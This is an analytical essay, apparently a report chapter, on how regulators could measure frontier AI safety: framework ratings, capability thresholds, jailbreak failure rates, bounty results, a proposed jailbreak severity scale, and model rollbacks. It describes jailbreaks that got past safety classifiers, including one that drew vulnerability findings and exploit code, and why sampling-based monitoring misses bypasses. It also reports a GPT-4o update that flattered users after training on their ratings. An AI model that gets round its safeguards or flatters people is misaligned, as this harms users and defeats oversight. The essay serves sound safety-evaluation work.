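*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared the published frameworks of twelve companies with SaferAI's proposal. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks and how it governs the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

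Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could check. The researchers calculated that a company copying the group's best practice on each criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis, the part that contains tolerances, KRIs and KCIs. This may be because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analyzing AI risk are still being developed.

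These scores measure how closely a company's written commitments match SaferAI's proposal. A company could score badly and be careful in practice, or the reverse. Some of the frameworks also have different aims. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a group that evaluates AI models, notes that Cohere's framework emphasizes risks in particular fields of use rather than only catastrophic ones. This difference probably contributed to Cohere's score of 8%.

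In a later assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators and gave them letter grades, using evidence collected up to June 3. On safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These last four had published no framework.

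The index's section on frameworks uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence, so it isn't an independent check on SaferAI's findings, although the judges did their own grading. The judges found that thresholds are still rarely quantitative, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. This matters because SaferAI's scheme depends on a developer stopping when it can't meet a KCI threshold.

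### The developers' case for judgment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective July 8, 2026) gives two reasons for avoiding fixed numbers and fixed commitments. The first is that AI is changing so fast that Anthropic can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or on which protections it will then need. Most of its thresholds therefore describe abilities in words. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use chemical or biological weapons. A developer whose model reaches that point should make a strong argument that the risk is low, using the best evidence available at the time.

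Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the one partial exception. The company will treat it as met if, among other things, it sees or expects AI capabilities advancing at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

Its second reason is that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

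Arithmetic supports the worry about relying on each company's own limit. If six developers each kept to a 1% yearly risk of a disaster, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 6% per year. This is mainly an argument for a regulator to set a tolerance for the whole industry and divide it among the companies. Anthropic similarly proposes that third parties should eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. It also concedes that, under its approach, developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

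GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that a company is better off being honest about its constraints than retaining commitments it won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

OpenAI's recent experience shows how judgment works in practice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) described preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the company's main policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI decided that Astra did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this threshold, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That describes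 the danger much better than a Cybench score would. But an outsider can't tell how close the decision was, or whether another company would have reached it on the same evidence.

OpenAI is rewriting the policy because its models are reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal requirements such as the EU's, and warns that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also handles legal definitions in separate compliance documents, so a regulator can't assume that a company's best-known safety policy uses the legal definitions.

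The developers are right that nobody can reliably predict which test will be decisive next year, and SaferAI's own researchers have shown how uncertain the numbers are. This is a good reason to leave KRI thresholds open to revision, but it does much less to explain the missing risk tolerances, because a tolerance is defined by harm rather than by a test. A limit of 1% per year on the chance of a given level of damage means the same thing after a benchmark becomes useless. A company may have other reasons not to publish the chance of disaster it is willing to accept.

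### Capability scores as periodic indicators

Quarterly figures work well for a reactor, which stays much the same while its performance varies, but poorly for an AI model. A model's score on a fixed test changes little after release, except when better tools and prompts raise it. The developer also replaces the model within months, so the next figure is for a different product.

A threshold based on Cybench can go out of date quickly. Murray and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20%, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 was solving 55% to 60%. The threshold in the SaferAI example was about three times a leading model's score when the paper appeared, and models had roughly reached it eight months later.

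If the 60% threshold had been a real rule, it would have been informative only once, when a company first crossed it. After that, the benchmark would have been approaching saturation, the point at which leading models score too high for the test to tell them apart. The Future of Life Institute says that models increasingly saturated capability benchmarks in the first half of 2026.

Small benchmarks are also imprecise. On a 40-task test, 55% is 22 tasks and 60% is 24, so a difference of two tasks could determine whether a company had to upgrade its security. If the tasks were independent, a score near 60% would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

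Scores also depend on how hard developers test, so here too they are tempted to look less hard for problems. Campos and colleagues want developers to push a model as hard as a capable attacker would, using extra computing power and the best available tools. A regulator could compare the results only if it prescribed the tools, number of attempts and computing budget, or had someone else run the tests.

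It could also replace the benchmark every year and run the old and new versions side by side so that results remain comparable over time. But each new benchmark would need a new threshold, and Murray and colleagues found that collecting expert estimates for a single scenario takes weeks or months.

Capability scores are more useful as a trigger. A regulator could require a developer to start reporting KCIs once its model crosses a threshold. KCIs can change every month, even without a new model, as attackers find new jailbreaks and the developer fixes them. Some KRIs would also suit regular reporting. Campos and colleagues suggest tracking how much criminals use language models and counting the real-world incidents that appear in a developer's own usage logs.

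## Failure rates of safeguards against misuse

A developer that had to report KCIs would probably start with its safeguards against misuse, because it already tests them before each major release. Developers usually layer these safeguards, training the model to refuse harmful requests and then adding classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen conversations and block the ones that look dangerous. Either layer can fail by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a harmless one.

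A regulator could ask for any of six measures:

- The share of attack attempts that succeed on a fixed test set. The developer runs the same stored prompts against each model and grades the answers, usually with another AI model.
- The share of harmless requests that the safeguards wrongly block, measured on prompts known to be harmless or estimated from live traffic.
- The expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole class of harmful requests. Skilled testers attack the system and log their time.
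- The number of valid reports to a bounty program, which invites outsiders to submit jailbreaks and usually pays for them.
- The time from a report to a fix.
- Estimated bypasses in live traffic. Reviewers, or a slower and more accurate classifier, re-examine a random sample of the conversations that the safeguards allowed, and the developer scales up what they find.

### Attack success on a fixed test set

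OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model refused prompts that attacker models had written to get past OpenAI's earlier models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyberattack prompts (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%). On one set of biology prompts it refused 97.3%, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%. The width of the intervals implies roughly 350 to 400 prompts per category.

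Astra is probably much harder to jailbreak than Sol, but the test overstates the difference because the attackers built their prompts to beat older models. OpenAI also ran the test without the classifiers that guard the public product, so the figures measure only one layer of protection.

Developers also keep changing these tests. In the same document, OpenAI warns that scores on another set of safety tests are generally not comparable across system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. A regulator could see a trend only if the developer reran its older models on each new test, as OpenAI did here with Sol.

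A failure rate of 8.5% per prompt also understates the risk, because an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. OpenAI has another test that accounts for repeated attempts, which makes its results much more relevant to a regulator. Attackers adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt they are allowed.

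### No failures in 1,000 trials

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 harmful requests at random from all those it receives, and its safeguards block every one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1000. The highest rate that is still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

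If a safeguard has no failures in a test, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper limit on its failure rate. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 bypasses across 10 million harmful requests. To lower that limit to 30 bypasses, the developer would need a million trials without a failure.

Even this maximum is misleading, because the calculation assumes that future requests will resemble the sample, whereas attackers reuse and share the prompts that work. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the harmful requests people now send gets past the safeguards. A test of 1,000 such requests would find no bypasses about nine times out of ten. If someone then posts a working prompt on a forum, and 2% of the next 10 million harmful requests copy it, there will be about 200,000 bypasses, nearly seven times the calculated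 maximum.

Repeated sampling of live traffic could catch the copies once they appear, but the estimates would be rough. If reviewers found 2 bypasses among 100,000 allowed conversations, and the model had a billion such conversations that quarter, the best estimate would be 20,000 bypasses, with a 95% range of about 2,400 to 72,000 from sampling error alone. Reviewers may also miss a bypass for the same reason the classifier did. OpenAI also promises some customers that it will retain none of their data, so reviewers presumably couldn't sample those conversations.

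### Misses and wrongful blocks

The live-traffic figures that developers do publish mostly measure how often safeguards block requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's classifiers against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They ran the newest version in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that it would have refused 0.05% of requests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a fallback that sends blocked requests to a weaker model. SecurityWeek reports that at least 95% of early sessions never triggered this fallback.

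One system acted on 0.05% of requests and the other on up to 5% of sessions. These rates are not directly comparable as measures of strictness, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers also cover cybersecurity and several other subjects.

A block rate also counts both correct and mistaken blocks. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.05% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, it would correctly block 950 and mistakenly block about 5,000, for an overall block rate of about 0.06%. If the filter stopped catching harmful requests altogether, the rate would fall only to 0.05%, a drop that someone monitoring it could easily miss.

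Making a filter stricter reduces misses but increases wrongful blocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway to catch more of the harmful ones. Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which led to the model's temporary suspension. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

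SecureBio, an outside group that tested OpenAI's biology safeguards, measured both missed refusals and wrongful blocks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 33.8% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, and it blocked 1% of the harmless ones. Astra missed about half as many, 17.1%, but blocked 4.7% of the harmless requests. If a regulator looked only at missed refusals, a company could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

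SecureBio's results are also much worse than OpenAI's own. In OpenAI's test of biology refusals, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests and 97% of those with both harmful and legitimate uses. The two tests used different requests, and SecureBio may want a refusal where OpenAI's policy allows an answer. Whatever the reason, the gap between the two tests is larger than the gap between the two models in OpenAI's figures.

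### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

The best outside evidence on attack effort comes from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. If every system fails, a regulator can't use pass-or-fail results to distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones, but can still use the time needed to break them. Testers needed 10 minutes of expert time to get past one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for another leading model released six months later.

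The time needed to break safeguards depends heavily on which ones the testers attack. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, puts it at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A company could therefore look good by reporting only on its best-defended subject. In data from a public attack competition, the institute found almost no correlation between models' capability and their resistance to attack.

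The 2026 results are similar. The institute's testers developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, according to The Decoder. They also found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card for the model.

Each of these times comes from one search by one team, so it depends heavily on luck. If successes come at random, a system that takes 10 hours to break on average will be broken within the first hour about one time in ten. A regulator would need several teams to attack each system independently before it could treat the gap between 5 hours and 7 hours as a real difference between systems.

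### What bounty programs count

Bounties provide many more attempts to break a safeguard. Outsiders carry out the attacks, but the developer writes the rules, grades the results and publishes the figures. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's first large classifier study, estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relied partly on a survey of participants, so even the amount of effort is uncertain by more than a factor of two.

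Cunningham and colleagues later compared four versions of the classifiers. They gave attackers eight questions about weapons of mass destruction and counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got harmful answers to more than five of them. An AI grader counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many scoring criteria as an unprotected model's answer did.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 1,000 attempts | Live requests refused |
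|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production grade | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The production version has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single success. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a one-in-nine chance of producing one or none. The versions also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments over time. The safeguards may well have improved, but these counts are weak evidence of how much.

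The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, and the one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find. Either number could be reported as "hours to a jailbreak", but the larger one is the better measure of exposure because it includes the time spent by attackers who gave up.

Results also depend on who takes part. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the two-stage cascade. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the program did find such universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. This is a good reason for caution about the bounty results for Fable 5. Its public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. SC Media reports that participants found no universal jailbreaks and two that worked only on particular, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000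 submissions found none. Anthropic concluded that breaking the model's cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

The number of valid jailbreak reports would be a poor way to compare companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. A company with no jailbreak reporting program receives no valid reports. Companies that have one mostly grade submissions themselves, often by criteria that researchers can't see, and have an interest in grading them low.

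#### Time from report to fix

Time to fix is easier to define because it is the difference between two dates. Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, and Anthropic announced the classifier against the Amazon technique on June 30, so that fix took three weeks at most. Time to fix also lends itself to a threshold, such as a maximum number of days for the most serious jailbreaks.

The date a company receives a jailbreak report and the date it fixes the problem both need checking. Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence of instructions for building a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. A company that ignores a report has no fix time to disclose, so an outside body would have to record when the report arrived. Someone also has to confirm that the fix works. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the British testers got past them in GPT-5.5,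 but the testers couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

### Results with and without safeguards

A regulator can infer little about harm from a failure rate unless it is paired with a measure of what the model can do, as in SaferAI's scheme. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report both what a model can do without safeguards and how well the safeguards hold. Most of their examples included only one of the two. Their organization, FAR.AI, is a nonprofit that tests models for several developers.

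A regulator can use results from tests without safeguards to judge how much harm a bypass could cause and what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model. The results also help the regulator avoid mistaking a weak model with poor safeguards for a well-protected one. If the developer puts the same safeguards on a much stronger successor, the danger appears suddenly.

Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four older models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests to measure compliance. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on knowledge, but o1 complied with fewer than 15% of the dangerous requests and GPT-4o complied with 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it scored only 45% on knowledge, so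 bypassing o1's safeguards would probably give an attacker more than bypassing Gemini's. Their cut-offs were 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which they call arbitrary.

Anthropic now comes close to this kind of reporting for its strongest models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 also covers Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which only vetted partners can use. On tests of hacking skill, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detected the subject and routed the requests to that older model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from September, also covers two versions. But the company doesn't run every test on both versions.

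Fable 5's score describes the performance an ordinary user gets, and an attacker with a good jailbreak would get something between that and Mythos 5's performance. The level varies a lot because some jailbreaks make the model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The British institute, by contrast, found that its universal jailbreaks extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar unprotected model. A regulator should therefore also ask for the model's score under the most effective jailbreak known to the developer or its testers.

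### A severity scale for jailbreaks

When the Amazon report reached the US government, there was no agreed way to say how serious it was. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, describes the researchers as having apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. On June 30 it proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

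- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including other AI models.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

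In a fuller draft, Anthropic adds up the four scores to place each jailbreak on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically CJS-0. For all others, graders can raise the calculated level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic calls this an early draft and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. OpenAI wrote on September 1, 2026 that it was working with industry partners to define a common rating system, so no standard had been settled by then. Two days later, OpenAI published the Astra results, which used a different procedure. It first checked whether a jailbreak unlocked forbidden help, then how much it reduced the model's abilities. Four private testing firms found no jailbreaks that met those criteria.

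The scale could make a raw count much more useful. A total of forty valid reports in a quarter doesn't show how severe they were, but a breakdown of thirty-eight at CJS-1 and two at CJS-3 would show a regulator where to look. The regulator could also attach a response to each level. Anthropic already promises to begin deploying preliminary protections against the most severe class as soon as it confirms the severity.

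A regulator should not combine the severity levels into one score, because Anthropic says only that each level is several times more serious than the last. Suppose one company has ten jailbreaks at CJS-1 and another has one at CJS-3. The first company looks slightly worse, by 10 points to 9, if each level is three times as serious as the one below, but the second looks worse, by 16 to 10, if each level is four times as serious.

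Capability gain causes a bigger problem for tracking safeguards over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have scored high then but would be CJS-0 today, because every scanner now detects the flaw. That makes sense as a measure of added danger, but it means a company's record could improve because its rivals released stronger models, even if its own safeguards hadn't changed. If several companies had equally weak safeguards, each could point to the others' models and report no capability gain.

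In the Amazon case, Anthropic mainly argued that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same software flaws. Whoever chooses the comparison models therefore has a lot of control over the result. An independent grader should choose them and publish the score for each of the four criteria, so that readers can see why a total fell. The scale also covers only cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support it, but want developers to agree on similar scales for other catastrophic risks.

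### Making companies comparable

A regulator would have to fix at least four things before it could compare safeguard figures across companies.

Comparing failure rates across companies would require a common test set, kept hidden so that companies can't train on the answers. OpenAI partly did this by taking half its attack prompts from an attacker model that it had kept out of training. Keeping a shared set secret is harder, because developers run their models on their own servers and can see a prompt as soon as a tester sends it. The testing body would therefore have to replace much of the set after each round of testing. It would also need to develop the prompts against every company's models, because prompts developed against only one company's models would make that company look worst.

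As with capability tests, a regulator would have to set the attackers' resources, including their level of access. OpenAI's outside testers could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked them, which ordinary users can't. One part of OpenAI's own automated testing used an estimated 200,000 hours on high-end AI chips, not counting the attacking models. Expert hours alone will become a worse measure of effort as AI systems do more of the attacking.

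Companies and outside testers also differ on what counts as a harmful answer. The British institute counts answers that violate the developer's own policy, so fewer answers count as violations when that policy is permissive. Anthropic's bounty required a certain level of detail on most of eight questions, while SecureBio counts some evasive answers as refusals. A regulator would need its own list of prohibited kinds of help and its own standard for how complete an answer has to be to count as a failure. It would also have to specify which version of the product to test, because OpenAI has looser safeguards for vetted security researchers and stricter ones for accounts it considers risky.

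Finally, a regulator must choose who does the testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive and grade reports of jailbreaks, then publish their frequency, severity and time to fix for each model. It would rely on the jailbreaks people chose to report, so a regulator would still need a technical body to attack every company's model under the same conditions. CAISI, the federal testing center, is the obvious American candidate. It tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June fix, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found them "extraordinarily strong". To compare that finding with one for another company's safeguards, a regulator would need to know how many hours the researchers spent and what they extracted.

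## Model withdrawals and rollbacks: GPT-4o in 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026

When a safeguard fails or release tests miss a fault, a developer may have to withdraw a deployed model, return it to an earlier version or restrict what users can do with it. A regulator could easily collect the number of these deployment reversals, because a developer always knows when it has made one, but it is much harder to tell whether a high number is a bad sign.

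### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI sometimes updates the models in ChatGPT without renaming them. GPT-4o had five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update released on April 24 and 25, 2025, combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward signal in training. People often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI treated this as a safety concern, partly because many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

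The automated tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said its behavior felt slightly off. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' impressions, and later described this as "the wrong call". The user trial was especially unlikely to catch the sycophancy, because people tend to say they like a model that flatters them.

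OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday, April 27, recognized that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce much of the harm quickly. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users got it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The rollback was complete about four days after the release and about two days after OpenAI recognized the problem.

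OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception and hallucination, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the scores looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected few people to notice.

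### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, after company staff, private testers and the American and British governments had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. A person close to Anthropic said the US government had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic says their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of it almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a White House call about something else.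 Officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

At 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. At 5:21 p.m., it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, access to either model without a license. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, who had a script messaging Fable 5 about every minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived (Willison, 2026).

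#### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote in the letter that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Other officials mostly complained about Anthropic's attitude. One blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said publicly that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything and say the first call included no details of the threat.

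In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

These explanations don't fit together very well. If the model was too dangerous for foreigners to use, the danger didn't depend on how Anthropic reacted to the news. Yet a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

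There is also little published evidence of danger. When Anthropic tried weaker models on the same code, Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8 also found the flaws. All eight models it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and its comparison covered only what Amazon had extracted, which may not be everything the technique could extract. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. Officials told Fox Business that the workaround opened up the model's full hacking abilities. That is hard to reconcile with CAISI's assessment, which by Anthropic's account rated even the original safeguards highly.

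The order's legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had long held that using software remotely is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers has sued to overturn the order.

#### The return of the models and the cost of the new filter

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, a little over 18 days after the shutdown. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks the agreement (Sobhan, 2026,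 *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Fable 5 came back with the new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic did not disclose how often the classifier blocked requests wrongly, but a later figure gives some idea of how much its cybersecurity safeguards as a whole were blocking. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, Anthropic expects the new model's safeguards to step in about 60% less often per coding session than Fable 5's did. Part of the expected drop comes from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though it still may not write exploits for them. Amazon's technique had mostly got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities, so by September Anthropic was openly offering most of the behavior that had led to the suspension.

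### Other reversals in 2025 and 2026

Developers reversed or restricted releases for many other reasons over these two years:

- **July 31, 2025:** OpenAI removed a ChatGPT option that let search engines index conversations users had shared, after personal details turned up in search results.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then gave paying users the old model back within days because so many had complained.
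- **Around November 1, 2025:** Google removed Gemma, an open-weight model, from its AI Studio website. Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that it invented a serious accusation against her.
- **January 2026:** xAI stopped its Grok chatbot on X from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Regulators in several countries were already looking into the tool.
- **Spring 2026:** Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos at the US government's request, a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan.
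- **June 26, 2026:** OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, also at the government's request, and delayed the public launch.
- **August 7, 2026:** Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filters in the update described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. They now trigger about 85% less often on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology.

### What to count

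Adding these up would give a regulator a meaningless total. The return of GPT-4o in August 2025 was a commercial decision, the August 2026 change relaxed a restriction, and the GPT-5.6 decision delayed a public release without withdrawing anything. For a safety indicator, the regulator would want to count only cases in which a developer withdrew or restricted something after release because of possible harm.

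Developers would have some room to choose whether to label a reversal as safety-related, since reasons are often mixed. The flattering version of GPT-4o both raised safety concerns and irritated users. A company that wanted a low count could call such a rollback a quality improvement. It would be safer to have developers report every reversal with a stated reason and let the regulator decide which ones were safety-related.

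The regulator also needs to know who made the decision. OpenAI chose to roll back GPT-4o, while Anthropic fought the suspension of Fable 5. A government request falls between a voluntary decision and an order. The request concerning OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launch came two weeks after the Fable order, so it can't have felt entirely optional. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the launch, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has ways to limit their models if they don't follow the voluntary process.

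Counts of government-ordered withdrawals are a poor basis for comparing companies, because they depend on how the government treats each one. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models when Lutnick sent his letter. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the letter, but a company's count could still reflect its political relations with the government as well as the safety of its models.

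A regulator should also record the scope of each restriction, based on what actually happened to users. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists the options short of a shutdown, including limits on particular users, on how often they can use a model, and on features or uses. The Fable order was formally partial because it covered only foreign nationals, but everyone lost access.

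Anthropic and OpenAI could each honestly report one reversal or two. Anthropic suspended two models under one order and restored them in stages. OpenAI changed a system prompt on Sunday and began a rollback on Monday.

There is also no obvious measure of exposure for calculating a rollback rate. If the April release was one of GPT-4o's five major updates, OpenAI reversed 20% of them. If it had released each of the changes in that update separately, the same fault would have produced a lower rate. Smaller releases may well be safer, but a company could also split up its updates just to improve the figure.

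#### Open weights

Google could remove Gemma from its own website, but it couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded. The same is true of any model with open weights. A developer of such models might report no reversals for years, however many faults users found, and a regulator who ranked companies by how few reversals they reported would place that developer near the top. The developer should have to report that its models can't be recalled, instead of reporting zero reversals.

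This is one reason *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien et al., 2023) advises developers to keep control over access to their models and to take care with partners who hold the weights. It also limits what a government order can achieve. Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, but Lutnick couldn't have withdrawn it because its Chinese developer, Moonshot, publishes its models' weights.

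### Why reactor operators still report manual scrams

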